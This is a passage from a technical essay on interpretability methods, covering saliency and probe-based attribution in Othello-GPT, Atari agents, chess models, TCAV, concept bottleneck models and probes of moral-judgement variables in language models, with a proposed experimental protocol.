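When the network follows the rules, both probabilities are high, so agreement can hardly favour either explanation. To tell them apart, we need cases where the network breaks the rules.

### When the network has the wrong board

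Suppose that after the opening C5 the network fails to register that D5 has flipped, and still represents it as white. (A trained network would hardly make this mistake after a single move, but the position is small enough to calculate.) On the mistaken board, White has five legal moves, including B5, which outflanks C5 with D5 at the other end. In the real game, B5 is illegal. If the network predicts B5, we can compute the rules map for either board:

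| Disc | Score for B5, real board | Score for B5, mistaken board |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| D4 | 0 | 0 |
| D5 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| E4 | 0 | −0.05 |
| E5 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.18. On the real board, D5 is an obstacle to B5, while on the mistaken board it is one of the two discs that support the move. A latent saliency map that describes the network should match the right-hand column. To test this, the edits must start from the colours the probe reads, because turning D5 white would change nothing if the network already represents it as white.

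Such errors should be common enough to study, since the best two-matrix probes have an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board. Some of these errors will be the probe's rather than the network's, and most won't affect the predicted move.

Illegal predictions are also worth examining. Cao and colleagues divide them into moves onto occupied squares, moves onto empty squares that outflank nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the opponent. The last group overlaps with the second, but it suggests that the network has confused whose turn it is. If so, its map should match the rules map for the opponent. If the network predicts a move onto an occupied square, the probe may read that square as empty. If the probe reads the whole board and the turn correctly, the network may have reached the illegal move by a shortcut, in which case the discs' scores should be low.

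A smaller network could serve as a control. Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks with as few as one layer and one attention head, and even the smallest predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could decode much of the board from one-layer networks, but editing the decoded board didn't have the expected effect on the predictions. For such a network, the rules program would produce the same map as before, while a latent saliency map should look little like it. However, only the linear readout comes after the single layer, so the edits may fail partly because there are no later layers to process them.

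### A protocol

The following experiment would combine these tests:

1. **Networks.** Train five copies of the synthetic model from different random starts, one copy on shuffled targets, and a one-layer network. Make 20 random copies of one trained network, drawing each weight matrix with its original mean and variance, as Heap and colleagues did. Make another 20 that keep the trained embeddings.
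2. **Probes.** For every network, train two sets of linear probes for *mine*, *yours* and *empty* on separate games. Report errors about occupancy and colour separately.
3. **Edits.** Flip one disc at a time, starting from the colour the probe reads. Choose an edit strength that brings the reading into its usual range for the new colour, without checking whether the predicted moves are legal. Repeat with random vectors of the same length.
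4. **Positions.** Take 1,000 ordinary positions from different games, 1,000 in which a misread disc changes whether the top-ranked move is legal, and 1,000 in which that move is illegal. At an error rate of 0.01%, finding the illegal moves takes about 170,000 games, and Li and colleagues' validation set has 3.8 million. Explain the same move in every network.
5. **Comparison.** Compute the signed rank correlation between maps over the occupied squares. Report the size of the scores as well, because ranks ignore it.
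6. **Null maps.** Compute the rules map for the real board and for the decoded board, and compare every network's map with both.

A single pair of maps is weak evidence, because with 20 discs the rank correlation of two unrelated maps has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23. Averaging over 1,000 independent positions reduces this to about 0.007.

To see whether the maps contain anything beyond the rules, we can compare two maps of the same network made with its two sets of probes. Let $r_{12}$ be their correlation with each other, and $r_{1R}$ and $r_{2R}$ their correlations with the rules map. The partial correlation is

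$$r_{12 \cdot R} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1R}\,r_{2R}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1R}^2)(1 - r_{2R}^2)}}.$$

If both maps correlate with the rules at 0.9 and with each other at 0.81, their partial correlation controlling for the rules is 0, so the rules account for all of their agreement. If the maps instead correlate with each other at 0.95, the partial correlation is 0.74. The same calculation for two separately trained networks would show how much of the remaining agreement is specific to one network.

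The possible results differ as follows:

| Case | If the map describes the network | If the map only follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, correct board | Rules map | Rules map |
| Trained network, misread disc | Rules map of the decoded board | Rules map of the real board |
| Trained network, wrong turn | Rules map for the opponent | Rules map for the player to move |
| One-layer network | Little correlation with the rules | Rules map |
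| Random weights | No correlation with the rules | Rules map |
| Shuffled targets | Nearly blank | Rules map |

Li and colleagues' published maps of the synthetic model appear to belong in the first row, where the two columns agree.

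## Does attribution to world variables work outside board games?

In Othello, the rules supply the list of world variables. Most tasks have no such list, so someone has to choose which facts about the situation to score and find a way to check that those facts affect the output. Video games differ only slightly from Othello, because the program that runs the game still holds its complete state.

### Atari agents

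An agent for an Atari game receives images of the screen and chooses joystick actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts its network so that the actions earn more reward. The agents studied by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, output a score for each action and an estimate of future reward. To find out which parts of a frame matter, the researchers blurred a small patch around pixel $(i,j)$ and measured how far the action scores moved:

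$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $I$ is the frame, $I'_{ij}$ the frame with the blur, and $\pi_u$ the vector of action scores before the network turns them into probabilities. This is a form of occlusion that blurs part of the frame instead of covering it. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain, whereas a grey square would add an object that isn't in the game. But the formula combines the changes for all actions and discards their signs, so the map doesn't explain the chosen action in particular.

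To check the maps, the researchers trained agents to imitate an expert agent and gave them a known cue, the expert's preferred action encoded in a few pixels at the top of each frame. Control agents got random values in those pixels. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games they tried. They then showed 31 students one agent of each kind playing Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 35.5% of the students chose the control agent after watching plain videos and 58.1% after the same videos with maps.

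Attribution to pixels was good enough here because the planted cause had a fixed place on the screen. Usually the viewer has to infer which fact about the game a bright region represents, and the map can't be used to check that inference.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, chose the variables before drawing the map. They gave a program small template pictures of the objects in Ms. Pac-Man and let it search each frame for matches. They then painted over one object at a time with the background colour and recorded the change in $Q(s,a)$, the agent's estimate of the future reward from action $a$ in state $s$:

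$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a).$$

Here $s_o$ is the frame without the object. A positive score means the object makes the action look better, such as a pellet, and a negative score means it makes the action look worse, such as a ghost. The method assigns scores to objects, but it does so by editing the image, so it doesn't decode anything from activations.

The researchers tested the maps on 40 people. In one task, participants decided whether a set of maps belonged to a video they had just seen. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In another, they predicted the agent's next turn. The group with maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group with ordinary screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. The maps did help in some situations. At one junction, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map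 group correctly expected it to keep going down towards the pellets. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still includes object maps among the field's methods.

### Changing the game itself

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, from 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps as evidence. Only 3 of the 46 had further experimental evidence. Some of the claims could hardly have been tested, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

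They proposed stating each claim so that an experiment could refute it: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then tested three claims with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. For each altered game, they drew blur maps, object maps and gradient maps.

**Tunnels in Breakout.** Strong agents often open a gap at the side of the brick wall so the ball can bounce behind it. Saliency maps highlight this gap, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. To test whether a gap elsewhere would also be highlighted, researchers shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The saliency pattern did not move with the gap, so it must depend on where the gap is.

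In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers, and averaged the results over 50 samples. All four changes affected the agent's reward, and resetting or randomising the score clearly hurt its play. But the score's salience stayed close to its original course. The change in salience correlated only weakly with the change in reward (0.04 to 0.27), and only one of the correlations was statistically significant.

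In the game Amidar, nearby enemies looked more salient than distant ones, as if the agent were watching out for them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and salience ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. The researchers describe this as no correlation, which is a little too strong, since one enemy had a highly significant correlation of −0.28 in the expected direction. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which they moved the enemies themselves. The correlation then lay between −0.06 and 0.04, and no effect was significant.

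Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. Their results support this but don't show that the maps were wrong. In Amidar, the maps highlighted the score, and altering the score did affect the agent's performance, but the maps couldn't show how the agent used it. The Breakout result refutes a general rule about gaps, but the original gap may still have mattered in the original frame.

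These experiments change the real state of the game, whereas a latent saliency map changes the state that the model represents. In the notation of the first section, ToyBox edits the world $W$, and the screen $X$ and the activations $Z$ change as a consequence. A latent map leaves $W$ and $X$ alone and edits $Z$. Editing the world has clear advantages, because the agent sees a properly drawn screen and nobody has to trust a probe. But if the agent ignores an enemy that has moved closer, the experiment can't tell us whether the network missed the enemy or represented it and had no use for it. A probe for the enemy's position would help to separate the possibilities:

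| Does the decoded position follow the enemy? | Does the action change? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network represents the enemy and may respond to it |
| Yes | No | The network represents the enemy, but its position doesn't matter for this action |
| No | No | The network may not represent the move |
| No | Yes | The network responds to something that the probe doesn't read |

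Only the top row needs an edit to the activations, to find out whether the response runs through the decoded position.

Changing the world is also not always possible. ToyBox can place an enemy anywhere, but no Othello transcript changes only the colour of D4. Even in a simulator, an intervention can unintentionally alter other relevant facts, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. The same problem occurs when an edit to one Othello square also affects its neighbours.

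### Chess from transcripts and chess from a board

Chess allows both kinds of explanation, depending on what the program receives as input. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trains transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games to predict the next character. The models receive a transcript of the game, one character at a time, and nearly all their moves are legal (99.8% for the larger model).

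Linear probes with 13 possible states per square (empty, or one of six pieces in either colour) correctly identified 99.6% of squares in the larger model, against 74.7% in a copy with random weights. As in Othello, the probes worked from the point of view of the player to move. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they applied their method to an Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the set of games was too small, and used 120 times as many. The success in chess suggests that a network can learn a usable representation of the board from human games if it gets enough of them, although the change of game may also have contributed.

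To test whether the model uses the board, Karvonen picked a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square from the activations. The transcript stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of the model's moves that were legal, over 5,000 positions with five sampled moves each:

| 16-layer model | Legal on the real board | Legal on the board without the piece |
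|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| After the edit | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% could partly come from the model avoiding moves by the deleted piece. The fall from 99.9% to 85.4% is harder to explain this way, because it occurs when the model moves another piece onto the vacated square, which is legal only if the deleted piece is gone. So the edit does more than block one move. However, 8% of the moves were still illegal on the edited board, and in a published example, deleting a pawn on C2 also made the model's other pawns less distinct.

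Karvonen didn't draw a latent saliency map, but this deletion is the step that one would need. There is one complication, because the model writes a move such as Nf3 as three characters. The probability of the move is a product,

$$P(\text{Nf3}) = P(\text{N})\,P(\text{f}\mid\text{N})\,P(\text{3}\mid\text{Nf}),$$

so the edit would have to stay in place while the model scores all three.

A map of the 64 squares is enough to apply the rules of chess, but it leaves out player skill, which also affects the moves people play. Probes could tell games by weak players (rated below 1550) from games by strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% in a random network. Adding a vector for high skill raised the win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. This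 may be because the random opening looks like the work of poor players, and the model continues in the same style.

If a program receives the board itself, nobody needs to decode it. *Explain Your Move* removes one piece at a time from the input and asks how much the program's choice depended on it. The method, called SARFA, works on Stockfish, whose activations it never needs. It combines two quantities. $\Delta p$ is the drop in the chosen move's share after converting the values of all moves into probabilities. $K$ measures how little the removal disturbs the ranking among the other moves:

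$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{\text{KL}}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is 0 if the other moves keep the same probabilities relative to each other. $S$ is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, so a piece scores high only if both are high.

SARFA uses only moves that are legal both before and after the change, which would remove the false signals in the Othello position after C5. Flipping C5, D5 or E5 gives White new moves, but C4's share of the probability among the remaining old moves doesn't change, so $\Delta p = 0$ and all three discs score 0. D4 needs an extra convention because flipping it makes C4 illegal. If an illegal move is given probability 0, then $\Delta p = 1/3$ and $K = 1$, so D4 scores 0.5. Flipping E4 leaves White with no legal moves, so the formula doesn't apply.

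Forty chess players solved puzzles with different maps of the correct move:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67 seconds |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 71 seconds |
| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102 seconds |

Players did worse with the older maps than with no map. (The paper's text describes the maps in the bottom row as marginally better than none, which contradicts its own figures.) Each map explained the solution, so a good map acted as a hint. The study therefore shows that SARFA finds the pieces that people consider relevant. Those may not be the pieces that Stockfish's calculation depended on, although removing a piece from Stockfish's input does at least test this directly.

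### Concepts in images

A photograph has no official list of world variables, so image researchers use concepts that people supply. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the user defines a concept with examples. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things, about 30 in some of the experiments, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the model's activations for the two sets at some layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations for the striped pictures.

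For each zebra photograph, the method takes the slope of the zebra score along $v$, as in the first-order version of a latent saliency map:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f_l(x)) \cdot v.$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$, and $h$ computes the class score from it. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive slope. It describes the whole class, whereas a saliency map describes a single picture.

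The share doesn't depend on the size of the slope, so a high score is evidence about the direction of an effect but not its strength. A concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra photograph scores 1, while one with a large positive effect on 60% of them scores 0.6.

A classifier also returns a vector for meaningless concepts. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train about 500 vectors with different sets of random pictures and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This removes unstable concepts but can't guarantee that a stable one means what its name suggests. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, possibly because the vector had picked up the suits and ties that accompany CEOs in the example photographs.

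The researchers also compared TCAV with saliency maps on captioned images. Each network could use the picture, the caption or both, and the researchers knew approximately how much it relied on each. TCAV scores closely tracked this reliance, but people could not work it out from the saliency maps. Even when a map marks the right pixels, the viewer still has to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, while TCAV gives a separate number for each.

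### Building the concepts into the network

TCAV depends on the network having learned a direction for the concept. A concept bottleneck model doesn't leave this to chance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one part of a network, $g$, to predict a list of concepts from the image, and another part, $f$, to predict the answer from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

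For knee X-rays, the list has 10 clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and the answer is the severity of arthritis. For photographs of 200 bird species, the list has 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Specialists or annotators provide the correct values for training.

Intervening on such a model is simple because nobody has to search for an edit or worry about later layers restoring the old value. If the model predicts a bone spur and the radiologist sees that it is an artefact, she changes that number and $f$ computes a new grade. The researchers found that correcting some concepts this way substantially improved accuracy.

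Correcting a value in the model, like editing Othello-GPT's board, changes what the model represents, not the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make its predicted arthritis grade more accurate, but reducing the real swelling would not cure the arthritis.

The bottleneck costs little accuracy on these tasks:

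| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (read by a linear probe) |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Bottleneck, $f$ trained on the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |

The last column also shows that a linear probe on the ordinary network got about three times as many attributes wrong as the bottleneck models did. A network can identify a species without working out the colour of its wings. The clean linear board in Othello-GPT may therefore be a favourable case for decoding, where the task practically forces the network to compute the variables that the researchers want.

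By design, the output depends on the activations only through $\hat{c}$, so the numbers in $\hat{c}$ have the causal completeness that Othello-GPT lacks, but the concepts they are named after may not. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, and the model outputs 0.9 for "black wings" when shown a crow and 0.8 when shown a raven. Both values round to 1, so the concept is always correct, but $f$ can still use the difference between them to distinguish the species. A map over concepts would credit the black wings for the prediction "crow", although both birds have them.

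This is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

which means that the predicted concept carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. In the bird example, with equally many crows and ravens, the true concept carries no information about the species and the predicted one carries a full bit. The same paper credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing in 2021 that label predictors can exploit such continuous values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) likewise stresses that accurate concepts can leak. It detects this by predicting the answer from the concepts that should be least informative, and checking whether the predicted values do better than the true ones.

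Training $f$ on the true concepts prevents it from learning to use the decimals. On the birds, this raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%, so leakage may account for part of the lower error. The way Koh and colleagues cleaned the bird data could also encourage leakage. They gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a crow counts as black-winged even if its wings don't show in the photograph. The network then has to infer wing colour from whatever reveals the species.

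*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports a related failure, in which predicted concepts traced back to the image didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. This evidence relies on other interpretability methods, which have their own problems, but it fits the bird example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out the underlying problem, that training requires each part of the representation to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. The paper proposes also requiring the concept to predict its part of the representation.

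Low leakage doesn't guarantee that a model's concepts explain its prediction either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model, using one training run each. Leakage, measured as extra information about the answer, was 0.052 for the ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for a type called ECBM. ECBM's leakage is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a map over those concepts would explain very little of the prediction.

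### Variables for a moral judgement

In language models, the situation behind the text can be almost anything, and researchers usually take their variables from a theory about the task. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, studied how models judge responsibility and blame. "Attribution" here has its psychological meaning, the way people assign responsibility for an event. Psychologists have proposed several factors that shape such judgements, and the study uses five of them:

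- intention (did the person act deliberately?)
- voluntariness (did they act freely?)
- foreknowledge (could they foresee the outcome?)
- controllability (could they have prevented it?)
- obligation (did they have a duty to prevent it?)

One of the stories concerns an artillery exercise. A general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning inside one of them and chooses that one anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The model has to rate each of the three as not at all, a little, moderately or highly to blame. Unlike the other two, the general lacks foreknowledge.

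The researchers trained linear probes for the five variables on five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using the activation just before the model gives its answer. In the larger models, the probes for intention and obligation were close to 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The models reasoned in writing before answering, so some of this information may come from sentences they had just written. This possibility weakens the case that the model keeps a separate internal record of the facts, but it is not an objection to a causal explanation of the judgement.

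They then pushed the activation along each probe's direction, after removing the part it shared with the other four. This is close to an Othello edit that recolours one square while leaving the probe's reading of the others unchanged. Blame, for example, should rise and fall with intention. An edit counted as successful only if it moved the answer at least one level in the predicted direction, and where both directions were possible, both had to work. A setting passed if edits succeeded on significantly more than half of the questions when compared with no edit, a random vector of the same length, and the vector from a probe trained on shuffled labels. The last control applies a label test like that of Adebayo and colleagues to the probe.

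Five variables, five models and two kinds of judgement make 50 settings at each depth. At 60% of the way through the network, 33 of them passed, compared with 6 at 20% and 9 at the final layer. Intention and obligation passed in every model at 60% and 80% depth, but controllability rarely passed. Edits to Othello-GPT also work best if they start in the middle layers. Yu and colleagues cite Tak and colleagues, who in 2025 similarly edited the appraisals that lead to an emotion and changed which emotion a model inferred.

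This is good evidence that small language models can use variables from a human theory, but it does not yet explain any single judgement. The test measures whether most answers move in the right direction under an edit strong enough to change them, whereas an attribution map would have to give a score for how much the general's lack of foreknowledge reduced his blame in this story. The same kind of edit could produce that score from the probability of each answer.

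*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) uses variables that a program can check. In one setting, the proof checker Lean determines whether a mathematical proof is valid, and in another, a Go engine estimates a player's chance of winning. The model writes a short rationale and then a claim about the result. During training, a linear classifier has to predict the program's output from the rationale's activations, which pushes the model to store that output there.

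On a synthetic task, the researchers replaced the rationale's activations at an early layer with those from another example. The claim changed to match the replacement in 73–89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the additional training, so the stored variable affected the output. But in a task about explaining computer code, the classifier reached 98.6% while the model's fluent rationales described unrelated algorithms. A variable can therefore be decoded accurately from the same text positions as a written explanation that has nothing to do with it. The models were small (at most the size of GPT-2), and because training put the variable into the activations, the result doesn't show what ordinary models store on their own.

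### Learned features instead of a list

For the attribution graphs Anthropic published in 2025, researchers train a replacement for part of a language model. The replacement is built from a very large number of features, most of which are inactive on any given text. The researchers name each feature only after training, by looking at the texts that activate it, rather than starting from a list. For one prompt, the graph shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph contains a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", and when the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

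The features for Texas act like a world variable with the value "Texas", except that nobody specified the variable in advance. A graph can therefore reveal a step that no theory had predicted, whereas the probes of Yu and colleagues can only find the five variables they were trained on. But an Othello probe's output can be checked against the actual colour of D4, while a feature has no correct value apart from the name someone gave it. Heap and colleagues found that such names can seem to fit even in a randomised model, so swapping the features, as in the Dallas example, is an important check.

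The graphs also contain error nodes, which represent whatever the features fail to reproduce and so show how much of the computation is missing from the features. A map of five social variables has no error nodes, so a reader can't tell from it how much is missing.

### When nobody can complete the list

An unlisted variable can do more than leave a gap in a map. It can also distort the scores of the listed ones. Suppose a model's activations store whether an act was intentional, $c = 1$ or $-1$, and how harshly the story is worded, $u$. Intentional acts tend to come with harsher words, so the average of $u$ is $\rho$ for intentional acts and $-\rho$ for unintentional ones. A researcher subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other to get a direction for intention, which is how Karvonen derived one of the skill vectors. The direction then contains some harshness as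 well. If the model's blame score is

$$\ell = \beta c + \gamma u,$$

an edit from intentional to unintentional lowers it by $2\beta + 2\rho\gamma$. With $\beta = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the drop is 1.6, although the model ignores intention altogether.

Varying the wording independently of the facts helps because it brings $\rho$ towards 0, whereas removing the overlap with the other listed variables doesn't help, because harshness isn't among them. Yu and colleagues varied the wording this way in the controlled half of their stories, where they changed the details and phrasing and assigned names and genders at random. For stories adapted from posts by real users, nobody can know everything that would have to vary.

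The test that compares two transcripts with the same board also works here. If the five variables determined the model's judgement, two stories that agree on all five would always receive the same answer. A researcher could change only the name of the accused, or only the tone, and count how often the answer changes. This doesn't require a probe, and it puts a lower limit on how much the list leaves out. For concept bottlenecks, a researcher can compare accuracy with and without a path that bypasses the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing this path can greatly reduce accuracy when the concepts don't cover the task.

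Adding concepts to the list now takes little work for images. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), people no longer need to label every example with its concepts, thanks to models trained on images and their captions. But a longer list still contains only concepts that people think of, and Atrey and colleagues point out that an agent may divide up its world quite differently from the program that runs the game.

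Dependence on something other than the world variables is also harder to interpret outside board games. If Othello-GPT's judgement of a move's legality depends on anything besides the board and whose turn it is, the model is using a shortcut, because nothing else matters under the rules. If a model's judgement of blame depends on something outside the five variables, that may be a prejudice about the name of the accused, or it may be a good reason that the theory left out, such as an apology. We can detect the dependence in the activations, but we need a view about blame to decide whether it is a prejudice or a good reason.
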